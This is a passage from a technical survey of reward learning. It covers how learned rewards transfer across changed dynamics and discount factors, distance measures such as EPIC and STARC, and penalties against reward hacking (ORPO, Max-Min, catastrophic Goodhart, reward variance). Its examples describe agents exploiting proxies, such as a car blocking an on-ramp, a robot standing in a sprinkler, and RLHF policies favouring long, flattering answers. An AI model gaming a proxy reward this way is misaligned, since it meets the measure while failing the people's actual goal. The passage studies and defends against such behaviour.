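The second theorem gives the same diameter of 1 for any change in the discount factor. It requires non-trivial dynamics, meaning that in at least one state the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next states. Otherwise the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and discounting does not affect which policies are optimal.

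For example, an agent can go from its starting state to the goal directly, for a reward of 0, or through a halfway state. The true reward is 1 for reaching the halfway state and 0 for continuing from there. The learned reward is 181 for reaching the halfway state and −200 for continuing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the longer route is worth 181 − 180 = 1 under the learned reward, the same as under the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.91, the longer route is worth 181 − 182 = −1 under the learned reward, so the agent takes the direct route.

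A wrong assumption during learning can do as much harm as a later change in the environment. The companion paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics when it interprets the demonstrations. For the standard models, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This limit follows from the triangle inequality, because if two rewards are 1 apart, no reward can be less than 0.5 from both. According to the paper, published estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably, so a wrong discount factor is a realistic error.

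### What the theorems imply for typical learned rewards

The theorems describe the worst pair among all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. They don't give the probability that a learning method returns a bad reward, or imply that a typical learned reward fails when the dynamics change slightly.

The distance of 1 is between two candidate rewards, and neither has to be the true one. For any true reward, adding a large enough multiple of D or −D to a reward turns it to an angle of 90 degrees or more from the true reward, or as close to 90 degrees as we like. The distance from the true reward can therefore reach about 0.71, but it can reach 1 only if D points in the right direction, as it does in the gamble.

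A small change in dynamics can do large damage only when the differences in reward are large. Suppose two rewards have the same average for an action under the old dynamics, and a change moves a share δ of the probability between next states. If the difference between the two rewards varies by at most w across those states, their averages under the new dynamics differ by at most δw. In the gamble, δ is 0.1 and w is 20 at t = 10, so the bound is 2, which equals the fall from 1 to −1. The theorems hold for arbitrarily small δ because they don't limit w.

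A learning method that penalizes large rewards would avoid the bad cases in the gamble, but this helps only if the true reward is also small. The sum of the squared rewards for the two outcomes is 2 + 2t², so a penalty on this sum selects t = 0. If the person values x at 11 and y at −9, the method still returns 1 for both, and the agent accepts the less favourable gamble when it should decline.

Skalse and Abate discuss ruling out bad pairs by restricting the possible rewards. If a reward may depend only on the state and the action, no two different rewards are related by redistribution alone, and the proof of the first theorem no longer works. But shaping and redistribution combined can still cause the same problem. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, accepting the gamble gives a reward of 1, leaving x gives t/0.9 and leaving y gives −t/0.9. These rewards don't depend on the next state,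 but accepting is again worth 1 at even odds and 1 − 0.2t when x is 40% likely.

The paper's example of a restriction that suffices for a change in discounting is a class of reward functions that each reward a single transition. It suffices because no two functions in the class differ by shaping. Few tasks fit this class. Any restriction also works only if the true reward is in the class and the learner always returns a member of it.

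The paper also outlines a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward is simple, or sparse, with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner returns a reward of that kind whenever one fits. A guarantee that holds for all such rewards then holds for the learned reward with probability at least 1 − δ. This is probably closer to how reward learning succeeds in practice, but it depends on knowing what true rewards tend to be like.

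### EPIC across dynamics

EPIC does not remove redistribution, so it assigns a nonzero distance to the two rewards in the gamble even before the odds change. Suppose the coverage distribution comes from an agent that accepts the gamble half the time at even odds, and nothing else earns a reward. The correlation between the true and learned rewards is then 1/√(1 + 2t²), so the EPIC distance is 0.46 at t = 1 and 0.68 at t = 10. Their STARC distance under the same odds is 0.

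The EPIC distance does not depend on how the dynamics will change. It is also 0.68 at t = −10. If x falls to 40% in that case, the learned value of accepting rises to 3 and the agent still makes the right choice. EPIC measures how much two rewards could disagree under some dynamics, which suits a user who doesn't know the new dynamics. When the coverage distribution has full support, EPIC's bound on absolute regret also holds for all dynamics and starting states.

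Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same preferences over all probability distributions of trajectories from each state if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. EPIC assigns a distance of 0 to exactly these pairs.

The standard is stricter than any agent needs, because no policy can produce some of those distributions under any dynamics. For example, the earlier pair of rewards that swap the values 1 and 0.5 between two outcomes of one action order policies identically under any dynamics but have a positive EPIC distance. A user who rejects a learned reward because of its EPIC distance may reject one that would work under any dynamics.

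An EPIC distance may not carry over to a different discount factor, because EPIC removes potential shaping for only one. In the example with the halfway state, the two rewards have an EPIC distance of 0 at a discount factor of 0.9 but different optimal routes at 0.91. DARD and SRRD have the same weakness. As with STARC, the user has to recompute the distance with the discount factor the agent will use.

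### Learning from experts in different environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited demonstrations from the first. Suppose an expert accepts the gamble with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is the value the expert assigns to accepting. At even odds, v is 1 for every t, so the demonstrations contain no information about t. If x is 40% likely, v is 1 − 0.2t, and the expert's acceptance rate determines t.

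The two environments also have to differ enough to determine t precisely. If we can estimate v to within 0.01, demonstrations at 40% determine t to within 0.05, but demonstrations at 49.9% determine it only to within 5, because v is then 1 − 0.002t.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour develop this idea for rewards that depend on the state and action, and for experts that maximise their return plus a bonus for randomness. Under dynamics P, the demonstrations leave open any change to the reward of the form

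Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)],

where S′ follows P. This is potential shaping, averaged over next states and with its sign reversed. These changes form a subspace U_P, which depends on P because the average does. Two experts with the same reward but different dynamics leave open only the changes that lie in both subspaces.

Earlier work showed that if the two subspaces share only constants, perfect knowledge of both experts' policies determines the reward up to a constant, and the reward then transfers to all dynamics. This is a yes-or-no condition on the rank of a matrix. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition isn't enough when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations.

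The counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the learned reward is its negative. In the first expert's environment, the next state doesn't depend on the action, so the expert is optimal under both rewards. In the second expert's environment, one action in state 0 changes the transition probabilities by a small β. The rank condition holds for any positive β, but the second expert is still nearly optimal under the learned reward.

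In a new environment, the agent can stay in state 0 or move to state 1 permanently. The policy trained on the learned reward loses about 4.81 compared with the best one. From state 0 it earns about 5.9 instead of 15.5, including the bonus for randomness. (The paper's formula for the new dynamics instead lets the agent leave state 1, but only the version described here gives 4.81.)

The paper replaces the rank condition with principal angles, which measure the tilt between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. For two sets of dynamics, the first angle is always 0 because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and is close to 0 in the counterexample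 when β is small.

Let θ₂ be the second principal angle between the two experts' dynamics. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the regret of the learned reward's optimal policy, measured under the true reward in any dynamics, is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here η and σ are constants that depend on the bonus for randomness and, for σ, on the environment and the possible rewards. The proof has three steps:

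1. If an expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, the learned and true rewards must be close once we ignore changes in that expert's subspace. They are within √(2ε̂/σ) of each other.
2. This holds for both experts, so the difference between the rewards lies close to both subspaces. If the subspaces meet at a wide angle, only a small region is close to both. Apart from a constant, the rewards are then within √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) of each other.
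3. In any dynamics, the regret is at most the square of this distance divided by 2η.

The third step uses the Euclidean distance between two rewards after shifting one by the constant that brings them closest. Unlike STARC and EPIC, this distance does not rescale the rewards, because their scale determines how much the reward counts relative to the bonus for randomness.

The constants make the guarantee very weak. A small example has two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, a uniform starting state, and the usual entropy bonus with weight 1. Even if θ₂ were 90 degrees, the paper's formula would multiply ε̂ by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸. A bonus based on Tsallis entropy reduces the factor to about 3.5 × 10¹². The number of demonstrations the paper's algorithm needs grows in proportion to 1/ε̂², so no realistic dataset would produce a useful bound in this case. Schlaginhaufen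 and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved.

Their experiments support the role of the angle better than they support the size of the bound. The researchers used a gridworld in which wind pushes the agent one extra cell with probability β. They learned rewards from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations and values of β from 0.01 to 1. They then tested the rewards in a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions rearranged. As the wind grew stronger, the second principal angle increased and the learned rewards transferred better to both new environments.

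A second theorem covers a single expert and a nearby environment. Let θ_max be the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and let D be the greatest Euclidean distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible. The regret in the new environment is at most

(2/η) · max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}.

When two environments have similar dynamics, θ_max is small, so a reward learned in one transfers to the other. This is consistent with the theorems of Skalse and Abate, which allow arbitrarily large rewards, whereas D is finite here. In the gamble, a finite D limits t, so a small enough change in the odds can't reverse the decision. The term with θ_max remains even when ε̂ is 0, because perfect demonstrations from one environment don't remove the ambiguity.

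Both theorems assume that the expert gives every action nonzero probability, and the guarantee weakens as the expert becomes more deterministic. They also assume that the discount factor stays the same.

### Choosing the environments

If varied environments make rewards transferable, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. A robotics lab can easily change an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that, in each round, chooses an environment from a finite set of dynamics and asks the expert for a batch of demonstrations there. The aim is to minimise the largest regret across the set.

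The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to estimate the weights. An environment is informative about a change in the weights if that change would noticeably alter the optimal policy there. If the change wouldn't alter the optimal policy at all, as with potential shaping or changes to rewards in unreachable states, the learner can't detect it from demonstrations in that environment.

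The algorithm first cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide the choice of environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest information gain, which compares what the learner would find out from that environment with what it already knows.

Suppose the reward has two unknown weights. Environments A and B each provide one unit of information about the first weight, and C provides one unit about the second. After one visit to each, the learner has two units on the first weight and one on the second. The gain from another visit is 1/2 for A or B and 1 for C, so the algorithm picks C. Cycling through the environments would keep using two thirds of the demonstrations on the first weight.

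The same quantity appears in the transfer guarantee. After the first phase, the regret in each environment is at most a constant times the environment's information gain times the squared radius of the confidence region for the weights. The bound is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain.

The largest regret across the set falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments are available. The same rate holds for dynamics outside the set, but with an extra error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error is expected because behaviour under new dynamics can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

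In experiments by Villin and colleagues, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes a known bonus for randomness and correctly chosen features. If the expert is somewhat suboptimal, the error grows in proportion to that suboptimality.

### Choosing the measure by the intended use

A single distance may also be the wrong tool when the use of the reward is known. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose defining the error by the application. Each application has a set of possible outputs and a loss that depends on the output and the true reward:

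- For planning under new dynamics, the output is a policy and the loss is its regret under those dynamics.
- For imitation, the output is a policy and the loss is the difference between its return and that of the policy it imitates.
- For judging a preference between two trajectories, the output is a number and the loss is its error as an estimate of the difference in their returns.
- If the purpose is to learn the reward itself, the output is a reward and the loss can be a distance, such as the Euclidean one.

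The true reward is unknown, but the feedback limits it to a set of feasible rewards. Most methods pick one of these and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application.

In the gamble, suppose demonstrations at even odds establish that accepting is worth 1, and t is known to lie between −10 and 10. The feedback then has an uninformativeness of 0 for planning at even odds, because accepting is certainly right. If x is instead 40% likely, accepting could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Always accepting risks a loss of 1, and always declining risks a loss of 3. Accepting with probability 3/4 limits the loss to 0.75 in both extreme cases, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss, so the same feedback has an uninformativeness of 0.75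 for planning at these odds.

This is more useful than a diameter of 1 because it gives the loss for a specific decision and the policy that minimises that loss. However, the user must know the new dynamics and the feasible set, and then solve an optimisation problem that may be hard. The paper's algorithm covers only judging a preference between two policies. The approach also can't certify a reward for uses that nobody has yet specified, and such certification is the main reason to want a general distance.

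### The distances compared

The table includes the planning loss for comparison, although this loss compares a policy with a set of rewards rather than one reward with another. The bounds apply to a new discount factor only if the user recomputes the distance or loss.

| Measure | What it must be given | Regret it bounds | Changes in the environment under which the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
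| EPIC | State, action and coverage distributions; discount factor; rewards for impossible transitions too | Absolute regret, relative to the length of the true reward | Any starting states and dynamics, if coverage has full support; otherwise only where coverage includes both optimal policies |
| DARD | Transition model, action and coverage distributions, discount factor | None proved | None proved; designed for dynamics close to the model's |
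| SRRD | Coverage distribution, discount factor, rewards for all transitions in its formula | Absolute regret of optimal policies | Those in which coverage includes both optimal policies |
| STARC | Dynamics (or samples from them), discount factor, a norm; a fixed policy if it uses VAL | Normalised regret for any pair of policies, from above and below | New starting states, with possibly different constants, if every state stays reachable; no change in dynamics |
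| Euclidean distance up to a constant | Discount factor, rewards for all states and actions, the bonus for randomness | Absolute regret of the learned reward's optimal policy, including the bonus | Any dynamics, if every policy still visits every state with some minimum frequency |
| Planning loss | The new dynamics and the set of feasible rewards | Worst-case absolute regret over the feasible set | Only the dynamics and starting state the user specified |

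## Shift caused by optimising the learned reward

Training on a reward can move an agent away from the situations where somebody checked that reward, even if the environment never changes. In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true reward is higher when journeys take less time. In ordinary traffic, journeys take less time when average speed is higher, so average speed seems a sensible substitute for the true reward. But a car trained to maximise average speed stops on the on-ramp and blocks the cars behind it. Traffic on the highway then flows quickly, while the blocked cars never arrive.

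### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on cases like this. The definition uses a base policy π₀, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is any reward, learned or written by hand, that stands in for the true one. It is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that π₀ visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than π₀.

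The correlation r is the statistic EPIC uses, with the occupancy of π₀ as the coverage distribution, except that Laidlaw and colleagues correlate the raw rewards without removing shaping. In the two-room example, if π₀ acts at random, the correlation between R and its equivalent shaped copy is −0.49, so the copy doesn't count as a correlated proxy. Canonicalising both rewards first would avoid this.

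A learned reward usually meets the definition if it fits its training data well. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the learned reward's mean squared error under π₀ is at most ε times the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. But a high r does not prevent hacking. In the earlier three-action example, the learned reward ranks the worst action first, yet r is 0.98 when that example's ε is 0.001. Mirage also correlates strongly with the true reward under an expert policy.

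Poor coverage causes the hacking in those two cases and in the traffic simulation, because the base policy rarely or never does what the trained agent does. But the definition also includes hacking on well-covered actions. Suppose π₀ chooses equally often among four actions with true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives 3, 2, 4 and 0. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.53. An agent trained on the proxy always takes the third action and earns a true reward of 1, less than the 1.5 that π₀ earns on average. The cause here is the proxy's error on the third action rather than poor coverage, since π₀ takes every action 25% of the time.

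### A lower bound on true improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues then ask how far a policy can safely move from π₀. They multiply returns and occupancies by 1 − γ, so that the occupancies μ of each policy add up to 1. Let J and J̃ be the true and proxy returns, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. For any policy π that only does things π₀ sometimes does,

(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J̃(π) − J̃(π₀))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

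The left side is the true improvement over π₀. The right side is the proxy improvement minus a penalty for moving away from π₀. The penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

χ² = Σ (μ_π(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Dividing by μ₀ makes it expensive to do things that π₀ rarely does. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where π₀ spends 1%, χ² is about 0.8. If π₀ spends only 0.01% of its time there, χ² is about 100. With r = 0.8, the proxy return then has to rise by more than 6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement, compared with 0.54 in the first case.

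The proof takes three steps:

1. Standardise both rewards under π₀ and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. The remainder has mean 0 and standard deviation √(1 − r²) under π₀.
2. Switch from π₀ to π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity changes by at most its standard deviation under π₀ times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy improvement.
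3. The rest of the proxy improvement is r times the true improvement. Subtract the remainder's largest possible contribution and divide by r.

The χ² divergence is related to the coverage ratio K in EPIC's regret bound. It is 1 less than the average of μ_π/μ₀ over the policy's states and actions, so it is at most K − 1 if K bounds that ratio everywhere. K depends only on the worst-covered transition, while a brief visit to a rare state may add little to χ². Both are infinite if the policy does something π₀ never does.

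An agent can use the bound by maximising the proxy return minus σ̃√(1 − r²) · √χ². Keeping π₀ gives zero improvement on this objective, so the policy that maximises it can't have a lower true return than π₀. In the four-action example, suppose the agent changes each action's probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below average, until the worst action has probability 0. The probabilities become 1/3, 2/9, 4/9 and 0. The bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.21, and the actual improvement is 0.39.

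For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound guarantees no gain for any policy. The largest improvement the bound can guarantee, in standard deviations, is √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. This multiplier falls from 0.63 at r = 0.9 to 0.15 at r = 0.3, so for a given χ², worse proxies allow smaller guaranteed gains despite the bound's factor of 1/r.

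This definition of reward hacking also compares a policy with π₀, whereas the theorems on regret compare it with the best possible policy. A policy can therefore avoid reward hacking in this sense and still have large regret if π₀ is poor.

### Penalising actions or occupancy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences, already includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. For distributions P and Q, this divergence is the sum of P · ln(P/Q). Laidlaw and colleagues object both to using the KL divergence and to comparing action probabilities.

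Small changes in action can add up to large changes in how much time the agent spends in each state. In the glucose simulation, for example, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step stays close to π₀ in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that no penalty of this general type, however scaled, rules out reward hacking in every environment. In the proof's construction, the agent can move irreversibly from a good state to a bad one, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad one. π₀ makes the move with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states rises from a half to about two thirds.

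For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because its response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train language models over several turns or with tools.

### Results in five tasks

Exact occupancies are unavailable in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from those of π₀. Its output estimates the logarithm of μ_π/μ₀, which is enough to compute the penalty. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

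They tested it on the traffic and glucose simulations, a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The gridworld's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth task was RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

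| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
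| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | – |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. The occupancy penalty clearly improved on π₀ in the first four tasks, while the action penalties barely improved on it in the pandemic task and did slightly worse in the glucose task. The pandemic result of −11.17 still leaves substantial regret, since it is only slightly better than π₀ and far below −2.65.

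In RLHF, χ² did only slightly better than KL at the median, and its larger advantage was reliability. Across runs, another language model, acting as judge, preferred the χ² policies' responses to the base model's in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The range for KL was 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

These results depend on choosing the penalty strength using the true return, which nobody could do in practice. The full glucose results show that the choice matters. There σ̃ was 0.05, so the theorem's coefficient, σ̃√(1 − r²), can't exceed 0.05. At that strength the exact optimum can't be worse than π₀, but the median return of the state-action version was −113,300, compared with −72,600 for π₀. Either training failed to find the optimum or the discriminator misjudged the divergence.

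### Planning against the worst consistent reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the problem as a game. An adversary picks the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy under π₀, and the agent picks the policy that does best against that adversary. The adversary's choice has an exact solution. If z is the policy's proxy improvement in standard deviations, then its true improvement under the worst consistent reward, also in standard deviations, is

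r z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²).

The formula has a geometric explanation. Moving from π₀ to π shifts the occupancy by a vector of length √χ², whose component in the direction of the proxy is z. A consistent reward must agree with the proxy to the extent r, but the adversary can point the rest of the reward directly against the rest of the shift. Laidlaw and colleagues in effect penalise all of χ², including the part in the direction of the proxy.

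The next table applies both formulas to the four-action example and gives improvements in the units of the true reward.

| Policy | χ² | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case of Liu and colleagues | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the third action | 3 | −0.61 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1/3, 2/9, 4/9 and 0 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Here the worst case is also the actual result. The two formulas always give the same answer on whether a policy is certain to improve, since both are positive exactly when z is greater than √((1 − r²) χ²). But they give different sizes for the improvement, so they can lead to different policies.

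Liu and colleagues compared their method, Max-Min, with ORPO on the same five tasks. The worst-case scores are in standard deviations of reward under π₀, and π₀ scores 0.

| Task | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min | True return, π₀ | True return, ORPO | True return, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
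| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Gridworld | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| RLHF | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-Min has the better worst case throughout, often by a very large margin. Under the true reward, it performs better on two tasks and worse on three. This is a reasonable trade-off for robustness if the true reward is unknown.

But every worst-case score is negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat π₀. An exact solution of the game could not score below 0, since the agent could keep π₀, so the training stopped well short of the optimum. The good true returns are evidence that the actual rewards were much more favourable than the adversary's, not that the guarantee worked.

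The worst-case scores also leave out trajectories with states and actions that π₀ never visited, where the adversary could make the reward arbitrarily low. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in such states and actions. Training ORPO's discriminator more thoroughly roughly halved this share, and Max-Min reduced it to zero. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no unvisited cases, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

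A second version of the method gives the adversary less freedom by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. Against such rewards, the resulting policies had worst-case scores of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When the evaluation used the features of the actual true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. As with the restricted classes of reward discussed earlier, the guarantee holds only when the true reward fits the assumption.

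Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues choose the value that gives the best worst-case score, which doesn't require the true return. If nothing is known about r, they suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the distribution of proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If such a distribution has a finite mean, then for any target for mean proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

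The proof raises the probability that the proxy reward exceeds t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about t · (c/t) = c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. With heavy tails, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

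For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the base policy, and c is 10.

| t | Original probability | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The policy in the last row behaves like the base policy except in one case in 100,000, yet it gains as much proxy reward as the policy in the first row. If the tail were exponential, the same construction would require a KL divergence of nearly 10 for large t.

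The proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, the proxy return can grow without limit even as the KL divergence from the base policy π₀ approaches zero, while the true return approaches a value no higher than π₀'s. The trained policy isn't necessarily worse than π₀, but all of its apparent improvement comes from the error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

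This doesn't contradict the χ² bound, because χ² grows in the table while KL shrinks. KL depends on the logarithm of how many times likelier an event has become, and χ² depends on the multiple itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a gain of 15 requires √χ² to be at least 15 divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so a limit on χ² also limits the gain. This holds only if the standard deviation is finite, which the definition of r assumes. If the tail were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and χ² would shrink to zero along with KL.

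Heavy-tailed hacking is a failure of coverage even though the base policy gives every outcome a positive probability. The coverage ratio rises from 10⁵ in the first row to 10¹³ in the last. A KL penalty barely reflects this rise because the new policy so rarely reaches the poorly covered region.

Light tails can reverse this result. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true return grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(proxy reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, so this factor splits into one factor for each. Because the two are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward. If the true reward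 is normally distributed with variance 1, its average rises by 1/β, whatever the size of the error.

The weak assumption is that the error is independent of the true reward. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 but is zero for all others. Although the error averages zero at every value of the true reward and has light tails, nearly all the responses with extremely high proxy rewards are mediocre ones with large errors, and selecting more strictly doesn't help. Mediocre responses are already the most common, so more coverage would help only if it led to a better reward model.

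Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random sequences.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, too little to make it worth exploiting. The search found no sign that catastrophic Goodhart affects these models, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Too much training on a reward model is still known to lower true performance, so they suspect that the reward model's errors depend on the true reward.

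### Accuracy and the speed of training

Developers usually judge a language model's reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as people. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that accuracy alone doesn't determine how quickly a policy improves. Speed also depends on the reward variance, meaning the variance of the rewards that the reward model gives to the current policy's own responses.

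If the reward variance is low, the likely responses all have similar rewards, so training gets little information about which way to change the policy. Razin and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to 1/V^(1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Dividing V by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly during training.

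Their second theorem compares a reward model that ranks every pair correctly with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training on the perfectly accurate model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly. A more detailed version covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so the true reward can also rise at very different speeds under two equally accurate models. The theorem makes two simplifications: it treats the probability of each complete response as a separate parameter, and it assumes exact gradients. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with high variance worked better than training on the true reward.

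For example, suppose a policy gives a good answer 49.95% of the time, a mediocre one 49.95% of the time, and an abusive one 0.1% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the reward model gives 0.01, 0 and −1. The reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, but its reward variance is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for the true reward. Its variance is low because the two common answers get nearly the same reward, and the heavily penalised one almost never occurs.

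A correlation-based distance would detect this problem, because the correlation between the two rewards on the policy's own responses is only 0.25. It would not detect a reward model that gave 0.01, 0 and −0.01, because correlation does not depend on scale. Razin and colleagues normalise rewards in their experiments to remove differences in scale.

Slow training isn't caused by poor coverage. The reward model in the example ranks every response correctly, so labelling more responses wouldn't reveal any mistakes. The problem does depend on the policy, however. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that works well for one language model can produce rewards with low variance for another, which makes training slow. Testing a reward model without the language model it will train can't detect this problem.

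### Which responses the accuracy is measured on

Accuracy also has a coverage distribution, namely the prompts and response pairs in the test set. General benchmarks use fixed prompts and responses from other models. During training, the reward model instead scores the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark's accuracy may be misleading if the benchmark and training data differ substantially.

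Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 40% of pairs that involve long, flattering answers, which it tends to overrate. If such pairs make up 5% of the benchmark, its accuracy there is 92%. Training a policy on this reward encourages long, flattering answers. Once half of the policy's pairs involve them, accuracy falls to 68%, although the reward model hasn't changed.

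This is the same failure as in the traffic simulation. A test on the training prompts with the policy's own responses would expose it, but the result would soon be out of date because further training changes the responses. Each new test also needs new judgements from people or a more reliable model. The queries in *How to post-train on a surrogate* likewise have to cover more than one policy's behaviour.
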